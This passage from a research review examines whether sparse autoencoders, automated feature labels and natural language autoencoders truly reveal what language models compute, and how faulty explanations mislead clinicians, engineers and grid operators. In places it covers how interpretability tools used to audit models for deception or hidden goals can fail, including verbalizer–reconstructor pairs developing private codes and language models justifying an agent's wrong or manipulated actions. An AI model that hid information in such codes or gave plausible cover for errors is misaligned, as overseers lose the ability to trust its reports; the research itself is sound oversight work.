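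A feature's presence in all 96 SAEs doesn't prove that it belongs to the model either. The SAEs all learned from the same activations, so if information about rain dominates those activations, every SAE may have a rain feature even if the network doesn't use that information.

### A game where the answer is known

Researchers usually have no known answer to check a model's features against, but board games partly provide one. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. Researchers can calculate the true board after each move and check how much of it they can find in the activations. Changing the network's internal representation of the board also changes the moves it predicts, which is evidence that the network uses this information.

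Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained linear probes to tell whether each of the board's 64 squares is empty, holds a disc of the player to move or holds an opponent's disc. At the layer they studied, the probes were correct about 99.4% of the time.

SAEs did badly at first. In 2024, Huben and colleagues found only 9 of 180 board features in their SAE. Cao and colleagues scored many later SAEs in two ways. The first method takes the single feature that best tracks each fact, such as "this square holds an opponent's disc", and averages how well those features do. The best SAEs scored about 0.5, roughly three quarters of the maximum. The maximum is 0.667 rather than 1 because the calculation leaves out the facts about empty squares but still divides by the total number of facts.

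The second score measures how accurately the board can be rebuilt from the labels of the active features, where a feature's labels are the facts it predicts with at least 95% precision. Eight SAE designs with similar numbers of active features scored between 0.464 and 0.938, where 1 is perfect. The best SAE recovered most of the board and the worst missed a large part of it, although all eight worked on the same layer of the same network. A researcher who didn't know the rules of Othello would have had trouble telling which SAE to rely on.

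It is hard to say how much SAEs have improved since the early report, because a count of features depends on the cutoff for a match, while these scores are averages. The board may also be an unusually hard case. SAEs are designed for activations in which few concepts are present at once, but each of the board's 64 squares is always in one of three states, so 64 of the 192 possible facts are true after every move. The eight SAEs were hardly sparse, with between 184 and 260 active features for an activation of 512 numbers.

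Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, reach the more favourable conclusion that SAEs give more robust and better separated features than probes. Their evidence is weaker, because they compare a map of the squares that SAE features track with a map of the network's neurons that resemble the probes, and the two maps measure different things. They also found features that seemed to track whether a disc can still be flipped, but acknowledge that these varied between seeds.

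Even perfect recovery of the board state would leave part of the network unexplained. Cao and colleagues cite a study of a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. The model predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. A complete description of the board couldn't account for this difference.

### Whether the features help with real tasks

If an SAE finds the concepts a model uses, its features should make some practical task easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They picked the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes, trained a probe on those, and compared it with five ordinary methods applied directly to Gemma-2-9B's activations.

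Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would help a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. This design avoids unfairly favouring SAEs by trying many and reporting the best result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

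SAE probes gave no improvement on average when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions like these, where a short list of meaningful features might keep a probe from learning noise. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes also did worse when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test data differed from the training data.

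A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The label is accurate for English text, but a reader would probably assume that the feature detects mentions of living rooms in any language.

An earlier study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar advantage by letting the SAE probe use every token in the text, which raised the share of datasets where it outperformed ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token too.

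Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. According to Chanin, SAEs also did worse than simpler methods on a probing task relevant to safety. The team announced it would give SAE research lower priority, although the company released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs later that year. In another large test, described by Peng and colleagues, SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting 500 concepts in text and worse than plain prompting at making a model write about a chosen concept.

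These are good reasons to use an ordinary probe when the concept is known and labelled examples are available, but they are weaker evidence about whether SAE features belong to the model. The SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation, so a probe on its features starts with less information. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

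### How far to trust the benchmarks

The tests that failed to separate trained SAEs from random ones may be poor tests. In the May 2026 study of SAE benchmarks discussed earlier, Chanin also checked those benchmarks against artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, where one can calculate how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones.

The two benchmarks whose scores could get worse with training also did badly here. One, spurious correlation removal, trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then removes the SAE features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin tested it on an ideal SAE that had the true directions and activated them perfectly, and this SAE scored below 11 of 35 ordinary ones. With 500 features removed at a time, better SAEs tended to score lower. The other, targeted probe perturbation,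 checks whether removing the features for one class harms only the probe for that class. At the standard setting, its scores did not correlate with how well the SAEs matched the true directions.

Sparse probing did better, and its most reliable version used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE. But with 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE already had an accuracy above 0.99 on the artificial data, even though their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

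Chanin estimates that two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 on the older single-feature probing test before one run of each is enough to tell them apart. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the headline gap between trained SAEs and random baselines on that test was only 0.03 (0.72 against 0.69). A tie on such a test is weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good, and a high score is weak evidence that either has found the true features. Chanin couldn't check label scores or causal editing in this way because both need real language, so nobody knows how well they track the true features.

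### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Detecting a concept and steering a model towards it both require someone to choose the concept first. They argue that SAEs are most useful when the aim is to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline, or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. A probe can't answer either question, but an SAE provides a long list of candidates.

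Some of the negative evidence supports this. While testing SAE probes, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical in a well-known dataset. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. Through another feature, they found that the machine-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. Logistic regression could also uncover both problems, but the researchers noticed them first through an SAE.

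Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal Othello moves without labels by measuring how far OthelloGPT's activation shifts from one move to the next. This gave an AUROC of 0.68 on the original activations and 0.75 on the features of the best of eight SAEs. They picked that SAE using the same games, so the gain may be slightly overstated. With labelled examples, an ordinary linear probe reached 0.94.

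How much this defence helps depends on what the discovery is about. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can check this on new headlines, and it doesn't matter whether the language model uses the feature or whether another seed would have produced it. But a safety auditor who finds a feature labelled "deceiving the user" is asking about the model itself. The feature is still a useful lead, because the auditor might never have thought to look for it. To learn whether the model uses it, though, the auditor would have to test it in the original network, as researchers did when they replaced Texas with California. Not finding such a feature is little reassurance, since an SAE trained with another seed might have produced one.

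## Turning features and activations into sentences

An auditor who finds a feature labelled "deceiving the user" is relying on a few words that a language model probably wrote. An SAE has thousands or millions of features, far more than people can inspect, so researchers have automated how labels are written and scored. A newer method skips features and trains a language model to describe a whole activation in several sentences. Both methods produce fluent English, but its accuracy is hard to measure.

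### How a feature gets its label

A language model writes each feature's label after seeing texts that activate the feature, usually those that activate it most strongly. Researchers then score the label by how well a model can use it to predict the feature's activity.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a fairly thorough version of this process on 16,384 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three language models each wrote a label for every feature, and each label received three scores. The detection score measures how well a language model can use the label to tell texts that activate the feature from random texts that don't. The fuzzing score measures how well it can use the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activated the feature. The embedding score measures whether the label is closer in meaning to the activating texts than to the others.

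These scores can differ for the same label. Suppose a feature is active on the word "salt" in recipes, and its label is "cooking". The label would get a good detection score because it distinguishes recipes from other text, but a poor fuzzing score because it doesn't specify the word "salt".

### Scores that reward broad labels

A wrong label can also score higher than the right one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The table compares three ways to score four possible labels.

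| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both. It is the only one of the three scores that singles out "pet". The left-hand score can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because it uses only pictures that activate the neuron. People compute the left-hand score whenever they check whether a label fits a feature's top examples.

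Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests of the scores. They took a correct label and either removed it from half the inputs it applied to, or added it to random inputs until it applied to twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They tested 18 scores on neurons and probes from image and language models. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of the neurons and probes. Only five scores passed, including overlap and ordinary correlation. The score based only on activating inputs never fell when they added the label to random inputs.

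Correlation passed only when calculated on a random sample of inputs. Many researchers instead use a sample in which half the inputs are the feature's strongest examples, as OpenAI did when it introduced automated labelling in 2023. On such a sample, making the label too broad lowered the correlation for only 60% of the neurons and probes.

A calculation shows why. Suppose a feature is active on texts about coffee, which make up one text in 1,000, and its label is "hot drinks", which also covers an equal number of texts about tea. If p is the share of texts that activate the feature, q the share that fit the label and b the share that do both, the correlation is

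r = (b − pq) ÷ √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = b = 0.001 and q = 0.002, r is 0.71, well below the 1 that "coffee" would get. If the sample is instead the 25 strongest examples plus 25 random texts, the chance that the random texts include one about tea is about 2.5%. If they don't, "hot drinks" predicts all 50 texts correctly and also scores 1. The detection score probably has the same weakness, because it compares activating texts with random ones, which are seldom borderline cases of the concept.

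Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A passing score measures only how well the label predicts which inputs activate the feature. If every text in the sample that contains the word "refund" is a complaint, the labels "refund" and "complaints" will score the same, and the difference will appear only when a satisfied customer mentions a refund.

### The coffee feature and the coffin

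Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found such mistakes among public SAE features for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature near the end of the model is labeled "references to coffee", but it activates on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, it continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, it wrote about a "casket" instead. The feature therefore seems to affect whether the model writes those letters, whatever the word means.

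The label was probably an easy mistake to make. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in ordinary text, so if a language model was given only a few examples, none of them may have contained "coffin".

Another feature, in a middle layer, has the nearly identical label "mentions of coffee and related terms", and this label is accurate. The feature is active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened it, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. An auditor with only the two labels couldn't tell which feature tracks the drink.

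They also found a feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that is active on the exposure setting of a camera, and one labelled "Morocco" that is active on other words containing "mor". They selected these examples by hand and also describe several accurate labels, so their study doesn't show how common the mistakes are.

### How many labels are right

Kim and colleagues had three specialists each inspect about a hundred features closely, then used software to extend their judgements to the rest. They estimated that 45% to 51% of the 16,384 features had good labels. In most of the other cases, the specialists blamed the SAE, because the feature was active on texts with no recognisable pattern for a label to describe.

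The scores often missed this problem. One of the researchers prepared reference judgements for 233 features with the help of a language model. A rule based only on the automated scores classed 58% of the patternless features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as patternless, while the specialists identified 67% to 87%. But the specialists recognised only 55% to 75% of the features that did have good labels, compared with 84% for the scores.

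The estimate that about half the labels are good is therefore rough. It depends mostly on the software's judgements, which agreed much less closely with the reference set than the specialists' judgements did. The reference set is one person's opinion, and it contains unusually many difficult features.

Some problems appear only when someone compares two features. One specialist found a feature that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. A reader who sees that the "sta" feature is inactive might wrongly conclude that the text contains no word starting with "sta".

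### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe an activation in any words, while a list of labelled features is limited to the concepts in the SAE's dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

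An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in the place where its prompt would normally contain a word, and writes a text z of four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the same error that an SAE minimises, but here a text replaces the list of active features.

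The reconstructor is straightforward to train because it only has to predict a list of numbers from a text. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several texts about the same activation, the reconstructor predicts the activation from each text, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the texts that led to the smallest errors.

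This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some autoencoders began producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Anthropic's researchers begin with a warm start. They show Claude Opus 4.5 short pieces of text and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. After that, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it learned in the warm start.

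The warm start alone typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80%. The finished autoencoders therefore have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.2 to 0.4, which is low for a reconstruction from a few sentences of English. FVU measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, so these figures don't show how much of the text is true.

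### How much of the text is true

Claims about the text that the model was reading are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract such claims from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. Haiku judged 64% of the claims about general themes correct, but only 28% of those about named people and things and 24% of those about other details. The false claims were usually related to the subject of the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

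Public autoencoders for smaller models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four that Anthropic had released and found that the original text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims these autoencoders generated. This may overstate the errors, because a claim about what the model predicts will come next could be true of the model even if the text doesn't support it.

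The same explanations contained a lot of information. A language model given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One example shows how both results are possible. The text gives a singer's stage name and then his real name. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is about somebody's real name but gives several invented names instead of the right one.

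*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. In one of the released autoencoders, the rebuilt activation got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many cases in a control where the answer was known. Paraphrasing the explanation did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend mostly on the explanation's general subject, with very little penalty to the verbalizer for errors of detail.

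Training may encourage those errors. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. In Anthropic's Claude models, the rate of such claims stayed roughly the same.

A verbalizer and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which a false word stands for something only the reconstructor has learned to recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling them and translating them into French. They found little evidence of any, because the reconstructions got only slightly worse. But a paraphrase or translation usually keeps a false noun, so these tests could miss a code made of wrong facts. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content was known exactly.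 When an independently trained reconstructor read the same texts, the false words lost most of their effect. Nobody has shown that this happens in the Claude autoencoders, but testing with an independent reconstructor would be a better way to find out than paraphrasing.

### Starting from false statements

If training rewards true explanations, it should correct an autoencoder that starts with false ones. Researchers tested this in a summer 2026 experiment that Lek and colleagues cite. They used Anthropic's code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the guesses that Claude wrote for the warm start.

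In one version, every guess ended with a sentence about needing to destroy Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information about them and used up some of the limited word count.

In another version, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the resulting autoencoder with a normal one. A language model judged the claims and gave partial credit for partly true ones.

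| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false statements reached almost the same reconstruction score as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were still false after training. Training made its claims very slightly more accurate and the normal autoencoder's claims considerably less accurate.

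The false explanations contained some useful information. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the passage about the last word seems to matter most for reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start used only that passage reached 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn, for instance by staying close to the real subject.

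The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used. Even the normal autoencoder's claims were true much less often than those of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, so the results may not apply to larger models. Yet the normal autoencoder explained more of the variance, 0.70 compared with 0.61. Different judges checked the two sets of claims, but the gap in accuracy is large enough that variance explained looks like a poor guide to which autoencoder's claims are more accurate.

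### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld offer an explanation for these results. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that distinguishes that activation from others, but the text doesn't have to describe what the activation does in the model.

They imagine an explanation in two parts. The first links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second interprets it as a decision to break bad news gently. The words in the first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the score, even though an auditor would care mostly about that part. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not affect the score either, as long as the rebuilt activation stayed the same.

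Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, directly tested whether an explanation identifies its activation. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his explanations were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than his explanations did.

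The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A text that conveys "horizontal" rules out the last two. But the first two are opposites and average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the text.

Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. In the example, "horizontal" now helps because it rules out vertical directions that the noise had made plausible. In tests on three models, the share of false or unsupported claims was 9 to 17 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, but still between 61% and 73%. The explanations were about as useful. The new reward still measures how well the text helps recover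 an activation, not whether the text is true.

### Themes, repetition and edited explanations

Anthropic's researchers don't treat the reconstruction score as proof that an explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, recommends reading explanations for their themes and confirming important findings in other ways. Anthropic has used the method this way in audits before releasing models.

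An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and before anything in the message obviously suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. The Russian theme was useful even though many details in the explanations were wrong.

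The 64% accuracy for themes supports this advice, but it covers only claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no accuracy figure for claims about the model's reasoning. A theme can also be right while the reason given for it is wrong. For example, "Russian" may be an accurate theme whether the model has concluded that the user is Russian or is only more likely to produce Russian words.

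They also put more trust in claims that recur. They ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several of them were more likely to be true. This filter helps, but the repetitions are not independent evidence. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it could repeat the same mistake.

Deleting claims gave a similar result. On average, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the differences were too noisy to judge single claims. Removing a false claim related to the text also did more harm than removing an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that both results would be expected if the score rewards closeness to the subject, since true claims are usually the closest. They also point out that false claims did not become rarer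 during training, as they should have if the score strongly penalised falsehood.

The best evidence for the explanations comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line included "rabbit" before the model had written the next line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They added the difference between these activations to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with the new rhyme.

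This tests the original model's behaviour, so it is much stronger evidence than a good reconstruction. It suggests that the activation carries a plan for the rhyme, or at least something that influences it. But the edit might just have made the model more likely to write the word "mouse". When the researchers replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, instead of adding the difference, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 didn't change. Replacing the activation did change the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

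Another experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't tell it to. The effect is fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

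Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection between the activation and the model's choice, but they object to the conclusion that the activation is the model's belief about its reward. The activation could instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer, and the same edit would probably change the output in each case.

They propose checking an explanation one claim at a time. A researcher would edit one claim about what the activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would be practical for a claim about a rhyme, because it is obvious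 what to look for. It is much harder for a claim that the model suspects a test or has a hidden goal, because several internal states could lead to the same behaviour.

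## How wrong explanations mislead the people who use them

The harm a wrong explanation does depends on who acts on it. Suppose a delivery robot stops only at red signals, but its developer's explanation is that it stops for people. An operator who keeps reading "stopped for a person" is falsely reassured. An auditor who checked the explanations at crossings with signals may approve the robot for streets without any. After a collision, an engineer may spend weeks improving the part that detects people, which the robot never used. The company may blame the injured pedestrian for stepping out too late, because it believes the robot stops for everyone.

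Researchers have tested false reassurance more than the other harms, and mostly with explanations other than probes and SAE features.

### Clinicians and a biased model

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, regulators hoped that clinicians would catch bad AI advice by checking the model's explanations. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised test of this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

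The clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. They worked without AI on some cases, with a reasonably accurate model on others, and with a deliberately biased model on the rest. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw saliency maps, heatmaps marking the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI.

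| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have had no effect, but the study doesn't rule out that they recovered more than half of the accuracy lost with the biased model.

These heatmaps accurately showed that the model relied on features such as bone density, which reflects a patient's age and is not a sign of pneumonia. The clinicians still followed the flawed model's advice, so a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that its reader will notice a problem.

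It is unclear how far this carries over to probes and SAEs. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, and the clinician has to work out why. A feature labelled "elderly patient" would give the reason, which might make the bias easier to spot. But a wrong label might also be more convincing than a heatmap.

### Following good and bad advice

Explanations sometimes help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain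 was not significant.

Average accuracy can rise because people follow correct advice more often, even if they are no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the two separately. Plain-language explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

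Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either without help or with a GPT-4 diagnosis in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

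Their figures for wrong advice don't clearly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not reason this way.

The third format was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. With this format, the radiologists followed the top suggestion 80.0% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong. Doctors are used to weighing lists like this, which may have made the format more persuasive. But these rates are rough, because GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases.

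Some people may hardly read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) placed an attention test inside an explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw it failed, though the researchers admit they hid the test too well. Participants still improved from 65.5% to 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestions and explanations, so many probably got what they needed at a glance.

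### Feeling informed

People can also feel that they understand a system when they don't. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The correct prediction depended on whether one short stretch of each line contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked that stretch. For some participants, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place.

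Participants with correct heatmaps predicted 69.0% of the decisions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Yet 40% of participants at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with correct heatmaps. Even among the 23 people with correct heatmaps who predicted at least 80% of decisions, nine described the wrong rule.

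Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a bad one is worse than none. The overlap also isn't comparable to the share of variance an SAE explains, so these results don't indicate how accurate an SAE needs to be.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a tool that scores a chatbot's instructions for traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Like a linear probe, it measures how far the model's activation lies along a direction for each trait. Members of the public designed chatbots with either this tool or an ordinary interface. Those who saw the scores trusted their chatbots more, but both groups revised their instructions in much the same way.

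Karny and colleagues also found that users misjudged 11 of 15 traits. They checked users' judgements against scores based on the model's activations, so a mismatch could mean that either the user or the score was wrong about the chatbot. If the score was wrong, the added trust was misplaced.

### What engineers see in a feature's examples

An engineer usually learns what an SAE feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested a similar kind of explanation on 59 people. A simulated AI judged from an image whether somebody near a railway was in danger, and the explanation was five other images that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If all five had the same background, the AI was probably relying on the background and might fail when it was different.

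Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. They sensibly rated it higher when the images matched in the person's distance from the track (60.1) than when they didn't (48.5). But whether the backgrounds matched (55.0) or varied (53.6) made no significant difference. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, although the instructions had warned everyone that images could be too similar. When the distance varied, participants rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same, so they rewarded it for wrongly relying on the background.

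In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) watched five PhD students in interpretability use SAE features to study a model that sorts news articles by topic. For each feature, the students saw short snippets from articles that activated it. When they typed a snippet back in, the feature sometimes behaved differently, because words outside the snippet had affected it in the full article.

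Some features were active mainly on articles that the model had apparently misclassified. The students couldn't tell from the snippets alone whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled in the dataset. An engineer in that position might retrain a model that was working and leave the bad data in place. This small pilot didn't measure how often such mistakes happen.

### Explanations that nurses could not use

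Engineers also write explanations for other people. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students, many of whom had worked in software or data science, to explain a device that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The students had to write general guidance and an explanation of a single result for the patient. In the second of two experiments, the general guidance was explicitly for nurses and volunteers.

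Nearly all the explanations of single results in the first experiment highlighted parts of the image, often without a description of what the highlighting meant. One student printed the importance scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. The researchers judged that about 88% of the explanations required expertise in machine learning. The highlighting might have been accurate, but a nurse who can't interpret it could easily think the device had found something.

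In the second experiment, the students' grades depended on following a written policy that required plain language. They met more of the policy's formal requirements, but their explanations were hardly any easier to understand. The researchers made these judgements themselves, having interviewed medical professionals and patients beforehand. They didn't give the explanations to any nurses, and doing so might have revealed other problems or shown that some explanations were good enough.

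### An explainer for a power grid

The operator of an automated system may have only seconds to read an explanation before deciding whether to step in. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies a simulated agent that adjusts electricity generation to match German demand. At each step, a language model received the agent's estimates and its action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

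The researchers picked 20 wrong actions for each of three language models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of them (80%), and Gemini justified 19 (95%). The numbers in the explanations were correct, but the models presented the mistakes as, for example, caution about costs or a way to smooth out demand.

An action counted as wrong if the next change in demand and the action preferred by the agent's own planner were both in the opposite direction. None of these actions would have endangered the grid, since the largest was 5 megawatts on a grid of about 50,000.

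Raval and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. With 20 cases per model, the 95% confidence interval for an 80% rate runs from 58% to 92%, so they can't rank the three models. All the cases came from about eight days, and there is no record of how the researchers chose them. They wrote down the exact definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. In the prompt, they asked why the agent chose the action, which implies that there was a good reason, and they didn't try a neutral question.

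Automated labelling of SAE features may have the same problem. Asking a language model what the texts that activate a feature most strongly have in common implies that they share something, but specialists could find no pattern for many features.

In another test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps, as an attacker might. This shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from this period included any suggestion that the readings might be wrong, and GPT-4o called one of the resulting actions "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick". But the agent's ordinary error was about 403 megawatts, so the change may have been too small for anyone to notice. The researchers didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it.

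The study also included no human operators. The explanations could have given false reassurance, but we don't know whether an operator would have believed them.

### A worker behind an alert

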